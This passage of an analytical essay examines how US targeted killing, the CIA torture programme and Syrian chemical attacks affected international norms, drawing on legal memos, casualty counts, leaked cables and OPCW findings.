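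Asma Jahangir, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". In April 2003, the State Department's *Response to UNHCHR SR Report on Yemen Incident of 3 Nov 2002* (2003) refused to comment on the facts and told her that she had no authority over the matter. It argued that the United States was at war with al-Qaeda, so the law of armed conflict applied. Human rights law protects a suspect's life unless officials have very strong grounds to take it, but the law of war allows a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep or driving, provided the fighter has not surrendered, been captured or been put out of action by injury.

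The justification relied on classifying Yemen as part of a war and the men in the car as enemy combatants. The same government had decided in February 2002 that al-Qaeda's fighters could not be prisoners of war. The CIA could therefore kill a member of al-Qaeda as a combatant, but he could not claim a soldier's protection if the CIA captured him. Parks had already written in 1989 that terrorists could be in this position.

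### How many strikes, and how many dead

According to Drone Wars' *A deadly legacy*, President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had let the CIA kill or capture al-Qaeda operatives without asking for his approval each time. The programme grew slowly at first. The ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, cites press reports from early 2006 that confirmed at least 19 Predator drone strikes on terrorist suspects abroad since 9/11. A former State Department official said that strikes usually needed the host country's approval, but that in a few countries the president had decided "we can whack someone" without the host's knowledge.

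Strikes increased under Barack Obama. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked them, counted 57 in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Bush and 563 under Obama. Human Rights Watch reported in 2013 that research groups put the total in Yemen at 81 operations, one in 2002 and the rest since 2009, which killed more than 470 people. *The US War on Yemen* (2013), which the human rights group Alkarama submitted to a UN rapporteur, put the number of American operations there between 134 and 226 and attributed the uncertainty to secrecy.

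The government published no overall figures until July 2016. The Director of National Intelligence then reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same period. Officials said they had intelligence that outside researchers lacked. The researchers relied on press reports, local witnesses and families. Nobody could reconcile the figures, because the government did not publish a list of the strikes or of the dead. In 2019 President Donald Trump cancelled the requirement for an annual report on civilian deaths from strikes outside war zones.

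### Self-defence and the meaning of "imminent"

Harold Koh, a critic of the August 2002 torture opinion, became the State Department's Legal Adviser under Obama. On 25 March 2010 he gave the administration's first legal defence of its drone policy, according to *Obama Administration Announces Legal Basis for Drone Attacks* (Dworkin, 2010). Koh argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, that Congress had authorised force in 2001, and that the country could also act in self-defence. He promised that attacks would spare civilians as the law of war requires. He compared the strikes to the 1943 downing of the plane carrying Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

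Koh addressed the assassination ban in one sentence, arguing that precise attacks on enemy leaders in war or self-defence were lawful and therefore not assassination. Parks had made the same argument. Opinio Juris' *Assassination and the Koh Speech* (2010) noted that Koh might be the first senior government lawyer since 1989 to address the term with any authority.

War and self-defence justify killing within different limits. In a war, an army may kill enemy fighters whether or not they are about to attack, while a state that relies on self-defence outside a war has to show that an attack is under way or imminent. By claiming both justifications, the government could use the wider permission of war and still reassure people who doubted that there was a war in Yemen.

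The strain on the word "imminent" became public after an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and reputed al-Qaeda leader, in Yemen in September 2011. *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis* (Crook, 2013) reports that NBC News obtained an unsigned government paper on such killings in February 2013, and that the Department of Justice then released it. That paper, *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), concluded that the government could kill a citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda if an informed, high-level official found that he posed an imminent threat of violent attack, capture was infeasible, and the operation followed the law of war.

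The paper then said that an imminent threat "does not require" clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. It argued that al-Qaeda's leaders are always plotting and would attack whenever they could, and that the government can never be confident that no attack is about to happen because it may not know of every plot. It added that the government might get only one brief chance to strike a leader in hiding. The paper concluded that a leader who is continually involved in planning attacks is an imminent threat at any time. It counted recent involvement in threatening activities as support for this conclusion if there was no evidence that the leader had given them up.

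Parks had distinguished imminent threats from continuing ones. The Justice Department's lawyers classified a continuing threat as imminent, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the threat need not be imminent "in any ordinary sense of that word". In the ticking-bomb story, time is short because the bomb is about to explode, whereas the Justice Department's lawyers considered time short because the target might get away. The lawyers also counted the government's ignorance of any particular plot against the target, although it would normally be a reason for doubt.

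There is a serious case for loosening the imminence test somewhat. A government that waited for the 11 September hijackers to finish their preparations would have had almost no time to act. The British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, similarly told the House of Lords in 2004 that states could act on evidence of further attacks without knowing exactly where they would come. But a looser test needs more careful review, and the paper ruled out review by any court, before or after the killing. It also defined infeasible capture broadly, to include cases where capture would pose undue risk to American personnel.

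### The boats

On 2 September 2025 the American military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs, and it has since attacked many more there and in the eastern Pacific. Trump had ordered his government to designate drug cartels as terrorist organisations on his first day back in office. According to Military Times' *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels* (2025), the administration argues that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels. CNN's *A timeline of US strikes on boats that have killed 105* reports that the administration told Congress that those killed were "unlawful combatants" and that it could kill such people without judicial review.

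The administration describes the boat strikes in the vocabulary of the war on al-Qaeda, but most of the conditions for targeted killing in that war are missing. The 2011 paper concerned senior leaders who were planning to kill Americans, in a war that Congress had authorised. The 2001 authorisation covers those responsible for the attacks of 11 September and those who harboured them, not cocaine smugglers. The harm that the administration cites is death by overdose, which follows a sale rather than an armed attack. Capture is also possible at sea. By October 2026 at least 26 people had survived the strikes, and American forces had briefly held at least three of them, according to *A timeline of US strikes on boats* by Rios, Schmitz and Stiles. The forces sent these captives home within days, whereas an army at war usually holds captured enemy fighters for longer.

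The death toll from the boat strikes has risen steadily. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels*, report at least 249 people killed and at least 81 vessels destroyed by 1 December 2026. Counts differ, though by less than they did for Yemen. Military Times listed 66 disclosed strikes and at least 196 deaths up to 22 June, but AP's *Death toll from U.S. drug boat attacks continues to climb* (2026) gave 207 deaths on 4 June. Part of the difference may come from people lost at sea, since CNN's reporters also analyse search and rescue efforts and presume that about 23 missing survivors died.

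The military announces the strikes, often with video, but usually offers no evidence that a boat was carrying drugs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a campaign "shrouded in secrecy", in which searchers have recovered few bodies and little debris. PBS's *All the U.S. military strikes against alleged drug boats* reports that both Republicans and Democrats have questioned the president's authority. The first strike drew particular criticism because it left two men clinging to the wreckage, and a second strike killed them. Even if the cartels were at war with the United States, the law of war would forbid attacking people who are shipwrecked and no longer fighting.

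### Open killing and secret torture

The CIA's interrogation programme was secret, and the Justice Department withdrew its August 2002 opinion on torture soon after it leaked. Obama ended the harsh interrogation methods but expanded the targeted killing programme, which the public already knew about.

The US government was never fully open about targeted killing. *Killing norms softly* (Banka and Quinn 2018) uses the term "quasi-secrecy", which suits the years when officials praised strikes without admitting them. In 2010 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote a secret memorandum of about fifty pages to justify putting al-Awlaki on a kill list, and the ACLU had to sue for it. The government was open about the practice and its general argument for it, but withheld the detailed legal reasoning and the evidence against particular people.

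This partial openness probably made the change harder to reverse. By 2009 the public already knew about drone strikes, so news of one was unlikely to cause a scandal. Once legal arguments are public, a new president can also cite his predecessor's reasoning instead of starting again. Charli Carpenter saw this danger in calls for Obama to spell out his policy.

The comparison with torture is not conclusive, however, because the two practices differ in other ways. The law lets armies kill enemy fighters but never permits torture, so defenders of drone strikes began with a better argument. Drone strikes also put fewer American soldiers at risk and left no prisoners to testify. Openness has some value for critics too, because anyone can compare the boat strikes with the Justice Department's three conditions and see how far the government has moved.

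### Erosion, friction or a new permission

In *How Norms Die*, Kutz describes the "crumbling" under public fear of the restrictive regimes on torture and assassination, both of which the United States had once internalised. The timing fits his account, since the United States was criticising Israel for targeted killing two weeks before the attacks of September 2001 and had adopted the practice by November 2002.

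Mathias Großklaus objects that this view looks at one narrow norm at a time and overstates the effect of outside shocks. He sees the rule on assassination as tied to two larger ideas, state sovereignty and liberal thought, which had long been in tension. Officials could appeal to either idea to reshape the rule. The 1989 memorandum is good evidence for him, since Parks had used a state's right of self-defence to argue that the ban did not cover killing terrorists, twelve years before the 9/11 attacks. Großklaus explains why this argument was already available, and Kutz explains why the government began to use it on a large scale. Kutz's account is weakest where it claims that officials had internalised a ban on killing terrorists, though they had clearly internalised one on killing foreign leaders.

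Other scholars feared a new norm that would permit targeted killing everywhere. *Membership has its privileges*, a 2022 paper, called this fear overstated. It argued that states had so far confined the practice to violent groups outside the society of states, and that this society acted as a "firewall" protecting its own members. But that protection had already failed in January 2020, when an American strike killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general and therefore a state official. France, Germany and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement on regional stability that did not mention the killing.

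On 28 February 2026, at the start of their war against Iran, the United States and Israel killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later, Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta wrote in *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that neither state had directly killed a sitting head of state before. American plotters had repeatedly tried to kill Fidel Castro, but in secret. When American forces bombed places where Muammar Gaddafi or Saddam Hussein might be, officials maintained that their deaths would have been incidental. This time both governments embraced the killing and emphasized Khamenei's record without offering a credible legal basis.

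Duroy and Trenta think the missing legal argument matters most. A state that hides an assassination or pleads self-defence still treats assassination as something it must answer for. If it says only that the victim deserved to die, other governments have no legal claim to rebut. The Biden administration had already come close to this in 2022, when it announced the death of al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri with the words "justice has been delivered".

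One reader replied to Duroy and Trenta that the killing of Khamenei was plainly part of an armed conflict. Parks had written in 1989 that a head of state who commands the armed forces may be a lawful target, and Khamenei was Iran's commander-in-chief. Another reader answered that an unlawful attack cannot make an assassination lawful, or any state could legally kill a foreign ruler by bombing enough of his country at the same time. The first reader has a point about the law of war, because lawyers do separate the question of whether a war is legal from the question of whom soldiers may kill in it. But the United Nations Charter still forbids a state to begin the war without a valid claim of self-defence, and the ban on killing foreign leaders in peacetime gives them little protection if the killing itself can begin the war.

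Khamenei's death refutes the idea of a reliable firewall, but it is weaker evidence that a permissive norm has spread. The two governments that killed him had done more than any others to develop the legal case for targeted killing. Authoritarian states also killed their enemies abroad long before drones, as Bulgarian agents did in London in 1978 with a poisoned umbrella. There would be evidence of a new norm if other governments publicly defended such killings with the American arguments, or stopped objecting when others carried them out. The muted European response to Soleimani's death is an example of the latter, though fear of a wider war and loyalty to an ally could explain it equally well.

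## What the US programme did to the torture ban

Researchers have scored nearly every country's treatment of prisoners year by year, so torture allows a better test than targeted killing of whether American conduct changes what other states do. Schmidt and Sikkink used such scores, along with treaty records and leaked diplomatic cables, to study how the CIA's programme affected the ban abroad. They assessed the ban on the four measures of a norm's robustness: concordance, third-party reactions, compliance and implementation. They found no global rise in torture, but states that had actively helped the CIA had worse records afterwards. Their statistical tests support the second finding more strongly for other abuses than for torture.

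### A hidden challenge to the rule

The Bush administration never publicly claimed a right to torture. When reports of secret prisons caused an outcry in Europe in 2005, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said the United States did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances". In early 2006 the government set up a group of experts to travel abroad and defend its treatment of detainees. Judged by these statements, the dispute was only about how the ban applied to terrorism suspects. The political scientist Andrea Birdsall concluded that American practice had challenged the ban's content and meaning but not its validity.

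Schmidt and Sikkink disagree, and call the American policy "covert validity contestation", in which a government publicly supports a norm but rejects it in secret orders and legal advice. Their best evidence is the August 2002 opinion on the president's wartime powers, because it claimed an exception to a ban that allows none. The later opinions fit the label less well, since they argued only that the approved methods fell short of torture.

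If the real challenge to the norm against torture was secret, it could not have persuaded most governments, which heard the US denials. The governments that helped the CIA saw what it was doing, so any damage to the norm should appear mainly among them.

### Treaties and protests

No state withdrew from the Convention against Torture, or from the regional treaties against torture in Europe and the Americas. More than forty states joined the UN convention after 2000, but they were warier of supervision. Ten of them refused to accept the Committee against Torture's power of inquiry, compared with five of the more than 120 earlier parties. Four rejected the treaty's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, and Schmidt and Sikkink suspect that the conditions the United States attached when it ratified the treaty in 1994 gave them cover and wording to copy. Other states also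 objected more after 2000, when 26 countries lodged formal objections to reservations that seemed to undermine the treaty. Qatar withdrew its reservation, perhaps as a result.

Schmidt and Sikkink looked for reactions to American conduct in the 251,287 State Department cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. More than two-thirds date from 2004 to 2008, when the controversy was at its height. The cables record private conversations, in which officials have less reason to posture. They include nothing classified top secret and cover some embassies much better than others, so they are better evidence that a government protested than that it kept quiet.

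European governments protested early, with little effect. Dutch officials raised Guantánamo in every bilateral discussion of human rights from at least August 2002 to August 2003. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. The Abu Ghraib photographs and press reports of secret prisons in eastern Europe revived the pressure, and the Council of Europe and the European Parliament opened inquiries that found evidence of such prisons in Poland and Romania. The European Union's ministers made no public statement until December 2006, three months after Bush had acknowledged the secret detentions, and then only within a longer document.

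Some governments took practical steps. Dutch leaders feared a backlash at home if their soldiers captured someone who ended up at Guantánamo, which helped delay a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. The Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Denmark later made agreements with the Afghan government that guaranteed them access to prisoners they handed over. Finland's parliament held up an extradition treaty between the United States and the European Union until 2007 because American practice might violate the Finnish constitution. The Irish government reinterpreted its legal arrangements so that it could search American military aircraft at Shannon airport. Britain began requiring the American embassy to submit a request for every intelligence flight through the country.

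Part of the reason was that governments feared being taken to court for their own cooperation. In 2004 Keith McBean, an Irish foreign affairs official, warned an American counterpart that if a plane stopped at Shannon on a trip that involved moving prisoners, Irish lawyers might have to conclude that Ireland had violated the torture conventions. Schmidt and Sikkink therefore think that the expectation of enforcement protected the norm more than treaty membership alone did. The list of states that helped the CIA supports this view. Ireland and Finland were among thirteen states that helped only with flights, while Britain was among forty that did more.

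### Governments that borrowed the American argument

Other governments used American arguments and terms to defend their own conduct. In 2004 a European Union official told the Americans that Sudan had "borrowed the US concept of 'illegal combatants'" to justify some of its actions. The Gambia, which had let the CIA take two men from its territory in 2002, arrested at least 27 people after an alleged coup attempt in 2006, held them in secret and tortured some of them. When an American diplomat objected, the speaker of the Gambian parliament, Belinda Bidwell, replied that "the world is different since 9/11" and pointed to Guantánamo. In 2014 the government of Comoros subjected suspected mercenaries and coup plotters to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", and ministers said that enemy combatants did not have the same legal protection as citizens.

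Douglas Johnson, Alberto Mora and Averell Schmidt give further examples in a 2016 article that the USC Center on Public Diplomacy reproduces. American officials heard as early as January 2002 that Russia was studying the treatment of detainees for precedents it could use in Chechnya. In 2003 President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia suggested that certain rebels were "illegal combatants" outside the protection of international law. Mora was not a neutral observer, since he was the Navy lawyer who objected to the Pentagon's methods in 2002, but most of these examples come from US government cables.

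These governments had their own reasons to mistreat prisoners, and the cables cannot show that they would have treated them better without the American precedent. Sudan and Comoros were not CIA partners, so a government could pick up the vocabulary from the news. The borrowing still did some harm because it gave officials who had to answer for abuse something respectable to cite.

In a UN debate in 2007, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba cited the American record to argue that the United States had no standing to criticise anyone else on human rights. That argument presupposes that torture is wrong, and Schmidt and Sikkink count it as support for the norm, though the governments making it were often torturing people themselves. Schmidt and Sikkink found no state that applauded torture or declared the ban dead.

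### What the torture scores show

The CIRI Human Rights Data Project scored 202 countries on torture, using the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Each country received a score from 0 to 2 for each year from 1981 to 2011, depending on whether the reports described no torture, some torture or systematic torture. The world average worsened mostly between 1981 and 1990, before the United States challenged the norm, and stayed roughly level after 2000.

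Schmidt and Sikkink then compared other states with the forty that had actively helped the CIA by kidnapping a suspect, hosting a secret prison or torturing a prisoner on its behalf. The two groups' average torture scores had not differed significantly just before 2001, but afterwards the partners' scores became worse than those of the other states. Most of the change in 2006 and 2007 came from states outside Europe, including Algeria, Jordan, Malaysia and Yemen.

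A graph of averages cannot rule out other causes. *Partners in Crime*, by Schmidt and Sikkink, reports a fuller test covering 168 independent states from 1992 to 2011. It compares the change in each partner's record after it began to help with the change in other states over the same years. It also controls for population, wealth, regime type, political transitions, civil wars, terrorist attacks, trade with the United States, and US military aid.

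The 28 authoritarian partners' average score fell by about 0.29 points more than it otherwise would have on an index from 0 (worst) to 8 (best) that combines torture, political killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. The twelve democratic partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Poland, showed no significant change. Schmidt and Sikkink attribute this to democratic institutions and courts, though a modest effect would be easy to miss with only twelve countries.

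*Supplementary Materials to “Partners in Crime”* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2018) reports that the authoritarian partners' torture score changed by an estimated 0.004 points on the two-point scale, which is effectively zero. Their scores for political killing did not change significantly either. The fall in the combined index came from disappearances and political imprisonment. The imprisonment result is doubtful, because a check on the timing suggested that other states had improved more than the partners had got worse.

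The torture score is a crude measure, and Schmidt and Sikkink give two reasons why it may hide a real effect. A state that already tortured systematically had the worst possible score, so its score could not fall further. The State Department may also have written more lenient reports about governments that were helping the CIA. Both points are fair, but they only explain why the score might miss an effect and are not evidence that one exists.

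The finding on disappearances fits the programme best. In a disappearance, officials seize someone and then refuse to acknowledge it, as the CIA did with the people in its secret prisons. Schmidt and Sikkink call the way partner governments picked up such practices "learning by doing". In the five years before Kenya, Somalia, Djibouti and Ethiopia began to help the CIA, human rights reports recorded disappearances only by Ethiopia's government. In 2007 Kenya suspected 85 refugees of terrorist links and sent them to Somalia, where officials passed them on to Ethiopia. The prisoners could not contact their families, their embassies or the Red Cross, and many were tortured.

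### Other reasons the partners might have worsened

Publicity could explain part of the result, since monitors may look harder at a country once it is linked to a scandal. To test this, Schmidt and Sikkink searched the human rights reports for the names of 136 known prisoners of the programme. They found 19, in reports covering 48 country-years, and removing those cases barely changed the results.

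Selection bias is harder to dismiss, because the CIA did not choose its partners at random and a government willing to help may already have cared less about prisoners' rights. In the three years before the programme began, partners and other states had similar human rights scores, wealth and levels of conflict, but governments with similar scores can have different attitudes. Political Violence at a Glance's *Security-Civil Liberties Trade-offs* (2018) notes that in 1999 Britain, Poland and Romania, all later partners, abstained with the United States on a UN resolution about human rights and terrorism. The Netherlands and Norway, which did not take part, backed a resolution on the Geneva Conventions in 2000 that the United States opposed. The CIA also needed some countries only as places to stop, because its aircraft had a limited range. These partners are less of a problem for the causal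 claim, because a country's location has little to do with how its government treats prisoners.

Many partners also faced their own security threats. Ethiopia was fighting two rebel movements when it adopted secret detention, and The Gambia's arrests followed the alleged coup. The statistical tests count civil wars and terrorist attacks, but they cannot measure how threatened a government felt.

Finally, the programme may have given governments the means to repress rather than changed their beliefs about what was acceptable. The CIA paid Somali warlords to kidnap suspects and captured members of a Libyan group that wanted to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. If money and the removal of opponents explain the change, the programme still did harm, but not by weakening a norm.

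Schmidt and Sikkink accept that their data cannot establish cause. Most plausibly, cooperation with the US programme made secret detention easier for authoritarian governments already inclined towards it, but there is only weak evidence that it made them torture more.

### Courts outside the United States

Only Italy has successfully prosecuted American officials over the programme. In November 2009 a court convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, and two Italians of kidnapping the Egyptian cleric Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr in Milan in 2003. The CIA had sent him to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. The United States refused to extradite its officials, but the convictions made travel risky for them. Police in Panama briefly detained the CIA's former station chief in Milan in 2013. Cases against Donald Rumsfeld in France and Germany failed.

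The European Court of Human Rights had no power over the United States, so victims sued the European governments that had helped. In 2012 the court ruled against Macedonia, whose police had handed Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, to a CIA team at Skopje airport. It held that the team's treatment of him "amounted to torture". It then ruled against Poland for allowing the secret prison where the CIA had held Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri and Abu Zubaydah, for whom OLC had approved waterboarding. Poland had to pay the two men $250,000 in all. The court also ruled against Italy, Romania and Lithuania.

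These rulings left little doubt that a court would call the American methods torture, but the smaller states bore the consequences. Voters also punished governments for taking part. Political Violence at Glance's *The Political Costs of Abusing Human Rights* (2021) finds that left-of-centre governments, especially in democracies, suffered more at the polls than right-of-centre ones did. It suggests this is because left-leaning voters had expected their governments to protect civil liberties.

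### How a violation can sharpen a rule

In *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, Max Lesch (2023) argues that the ban survived, and that violations can even develop a norm if an international institution establishes the facts, declares that the conduct broke the rule and then writes that judgment into law or guidance.

In 2006 the Committee against Torture reviewed the US government's report alongside more than 3,000 pages from private organisations. It told the United States to rescind any method that amounted to torture or cruel treatment, including waterboarding, sexual humiliation and the use of dogs. In 2008 it adopted General Comment No. 2, a guide to what the treaty requires. Under the comment, the threat of terrorism does not excuse torture, and the treaty applies wherever a state has effective control, including in secret prisons abroad. The comment also states that the duty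 to prevent lesser ill-treatment allows no emergency exception, which addresses a gap that American lawyers had used.

General comments do not bind states, and the State Department published a detailed critique to deny this one any legal effect. But the UN General Assembly cited it in a 2008 resolution, and the European Court of Human Rights has since cited it in five decisions. Lesch also records that American officials returned to the committee in 2014, accepted that the enhanced techniques had been torture and assured the committee that the government had stopped using them.

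The history he gives includes a case in which an institution weakened the rule. In 1976 the European Commission of Human Rights found that British methods in Northern Ireland were torture. The European Court's 1978 judgment, which Bybee later cited, overturned that finding by reserving the word "torture" for treatment that deserved a "special stigma". Israel relied on the same judgment to defend its interrogators. When a violation reaches an institution, the institution can therefore either strengthen the rule or weaken it.

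### The repair at home

The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 left officials immune for past conduct. The CIA held no prisoners after April 2008. On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama formally ended the programme with Executive Order 13491, which also limited interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual.

A later president can revoke an executive order, so in 2015 Congress reinforced the ban with a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding", and in early 2017 newspapers obtained a draft order for a review of whether to restart CIA interrogations abroad. His first administration had not restored the methods by 2019. Schmidt and Sikkink credit resistance from the military and from officials such as James Mattis, the Secretary of Defense, who had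 told Trump that he got more from prisoners with cigarettes and beer than with torture. In 2018 Trump made Gina Haspel director of the CIA, although she had overseen torture at a secret prison.

Obama sought no accountability for those who had authorised or used the methods. The UN committee criticised this failure in November 2014, as Common Dreams (2014) reported. The two psychologists who designed the CIA's techniques did settle a lawsuit by former prisoners in 2017, for an undisclosed sum. The government's next report to the committee was due in 2018 but arrived in September 2021, according to its *Sixth periodic report submitted by the United States of America* (2022).

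By 2025 and 2026 much of the criticism of American conduct concerned immigration enforcement. Muslim Advocates' *Immigration advocates submit UN report ahead of United States’ rescheduled human rights* (2026) describes a submission in which 23 organisations allege record deaths and inhumane conditions in immigration detention. The UN Human Rights Council was due to examine the United States in November 2026, a year later than first planned. Advocates who testified in Geneva in August 2026 also objected to the removal of migrants to third countries, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Immigration Advocates Testify Before UN Regarding U.S. Human Rights Violations Against Non-Citizens* (2026). Such removals, like the CIA's programme, raise the question of what a government owes to people it hands over to another state. The Omega Research Foundation's *Civil Society Statement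 on International Day in Support of Victims of Torture* (2026), issued in June by a group of organisations, warns of policies that threaten the legal protections against torture.

Concordance held abroad, apart from some new reluctance to accept supervision. Third parties still reacted to violations, though slowly, and the reactions came mostly from democracies. Implementation grew stronger. The number of states with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 117 in 2017, and 61 states had joined a new protocol on preventing torture by 2011. Compliance fell in the United States for about five years and probably fell among its authoritarian partners, at least for disappearances. The lasting damage is to enforcement inside the United States. The only court to convict Americans over the programme sat in Italy and tried them in their absence, which officials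 will know if they consider such methods again.

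## Chemical attacks by the Syrian government

Between late 2012 and 2019, the Syrian government attacked rebel-held areas with poison gas hundreds of times. It denied every attack but never disputed what counted as a chemical weapon, whereas American officials had defended harsh interrogation by disputing what counted as torture.

Syria had built up mustard gas and nerve agents since the 1970s and described them as a deterrent against Israel (Honeyman, Heslop and MacIntyre, *The Fall of the Syrian Regime*). In March 2011 security forces fired on protesters, and the uprising grew into a civil war. By 2012 President Bashar al-Assad had lost large parts of the country, and his air force was bombing rebel-controlled cities. The first credible report of a gas attack concerns Homs, where six people died in a rebel-held area on 23 December 2012.

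### Counting the attacks

The fullest record is *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. It reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and judged 336 credible. It attributed about 98 per cent of these to the government and the rest to the jihadist group Islamic State. About 90 per cent of the attacks came after August 2013, when the government's deadliest chemical attack nearly led to American air strikes. Chlorine accounted for 89 per cent of the attacks.

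The researchers could not visit the sites, so they graded each report by the reliability of its sources. They gave the most weight to UN and OPCW investigators, followed by people who had dealt with an attack directly, such as doctors and rescue workers, then newspapers and human rights groups, and finally social media posts. They included a report in the dataset if one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources supported it. They gave it the top grade if an international body had confirmed the attack or three highly reliable sources agreed.

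Nobody had the resources to investigate hundreds of attacks one by one. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020) explain in *Methodology* that they sorted the attacks into types, mainly by the kind of munition. For each type, they established who was responsible for a few well-documented "hinge cases". They then attributed similar attacks to the same side if none of their better sources had named a perpetrator. The method is sensible, but a mistake about a hinge case would affect every attribution based on it.

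By May 2020 the dataset listed 349 credible attacks out of 519 reported. The latest was a chlorine attack on rebel positions near the north-western village of Kbanah in May 2019. Honeyman and colleagues re-analysed this version and attributed 334 attacks to the government, eight to Islamic State and seven to unidentified attackers. Of the 334 government attacks, 155 had the top grade and 110 the lowest.

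The well-known figure of 89 per cent for chlorine's share of government attacks is almost certainly a share of only those attacks whose agent is known. In the re-analysis, chlorine accounts for 67 per cent of all government attacks, because nobody could identify the chemical in 92 cases. The equally well-known finding that 90 per cent of attacks came after August 2013 shows that the government continued to use chemical weapons, but not that attacks surged. The researchers' record covers only eight months before that date and more than four and a half years after it, and the average rose only from about four attacks a month to about five. Reporting also improved after 2013, when foreign donors began to train Syrian doctors and rescuers to recognise gas, so the true rate may not have risen at all.

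The count is probably too low. Few people could send reports from areas under Islamic State, where Lütkefend and Schneider suspect that government forces used gas repeatedly in 2016 and 2017, and a munition that lands in a field may go unnoticed. Some errors inflate the count, since victims of ordinary bombing can also struggle to breathe. Most of the witnesses lived in opposition areas, and a few of the secondary sources were rebel organisations. To address possible bias, the researchers compared accounts that reached them independently and checked them against UN and OPCW findings.

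### What official investigators have established

The two international bodies set up to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria have attributed ten to the Syrian government. The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the UN and the OPCW ran together from 2015 to 2017, blamed the government for chlorine attacks on Talmenes in 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015, and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in 2019, has attributed six more. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, lists these as one attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, three on Ltamenah in March 2017, and one each on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Syria, which investigates human rights violations in the war, has separately attributed more than thirty chemical attacks to government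 forces.

The JIM and the IIT account for so few of the think tank's 334 attacks largely because of their rules. The IIT may take up a case only if the OPCW's fact-finders have found that a chemical weapon was used or probably used, and only if the JIM had not reached a finding. By June 2021 the fact-finders had examined 77 allegations and found use or probable use in 17, according to Rudaw's *Scale of Syrian chemical weapons campaign tracked*. That is a much lower rate than the think tank's, but the fact-finders often could not reach a site, and their failure to confirm an attack does not disprove it.

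The IIT is not a court. It works to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which requires enough reliable information to convince an objective and prudent observer with reasonable certainty. Its fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) issued in January 2026, covers one evening in Kafr Zeita, a town north of the city of Hama. The team spent almost two years on the case and reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It concluded that a military helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit, dropped a chlorine cylinder about 300 metres from an underground hospital. The gas killed nobody, but it injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more.

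The team also tested the theory that rebels had staged the attack. It found that faking the chemical traces on the cylinder would have taken a group of highly skilled chemists, and that nobody had supplied evidence of such an operation. Assad fled the country in December 2024, during the investigation, and the new authorities gave the team access to Syria and to official documents, which his government had never allowed.

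### Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Douma

On 21 August 2013, government forces fired sarin, a nerve agent, into Eastern Ghouta and Moadamiya, opposition areas on the edge of Damascus. Schneider and Lütkefend (2020) estimate in *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* that the attack killed more than 1,000 people. Honeyman and colleagues mention an estimate of more than 1,700, but their table lists only 1,603 deaths from all sixteen government sarin attacks of the war, so the lower figure is safer to use.

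UN inspectors confirmed within weeks that sarin had been used in Ghouta, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. Neither the JIM nor the IIT has since issued a finding on the attack, the deadliest of the war. The case against the government is still strong, because its forces used rockets of the same design before and after the attack.

On 4 April 2017, more than three years after Syria had renounced chemical weapons, a sarin attack hit Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Idlib province. Human Rights Watch's *Syria* reports that nearly 100 people died and quotes the JIM as "confident" that the government was responsible. Al-bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* describes the IIT's finding that the air force had also dropped sarin on nearby Ltamenah, affecting at least 16 people on 24 March and at least 60 on 30 March. Those earlier attacks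 attracted little attention at the time.

On the evening of 7 April 2018, two chlorine cylinders hit residential buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held town in Eastern Ghouta. Families were sheltering from shelling in a basement, and at least 43 people died. Chlorine rarely kills so many people at once, and Douma has become the most disputed attack of the war.

The OPCW's fact-finders took samples in Douma. According to al-bab's summary, their interim report in July 2018 found possible signs of chlorine, none of sarin, and no indication that rebels had made chemical weapons at two sites the government had pointed to. The final report of March 2019 found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In an internal OPCW document leaked two months later, Ian Henderson, an experienced inspector, judged it more likely that people had placed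 the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. A second inspector had complained in 2018 that a draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence, and that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. Syria, Russia and a number of Western commentators took these objections as proof that rebels had staged the attack.

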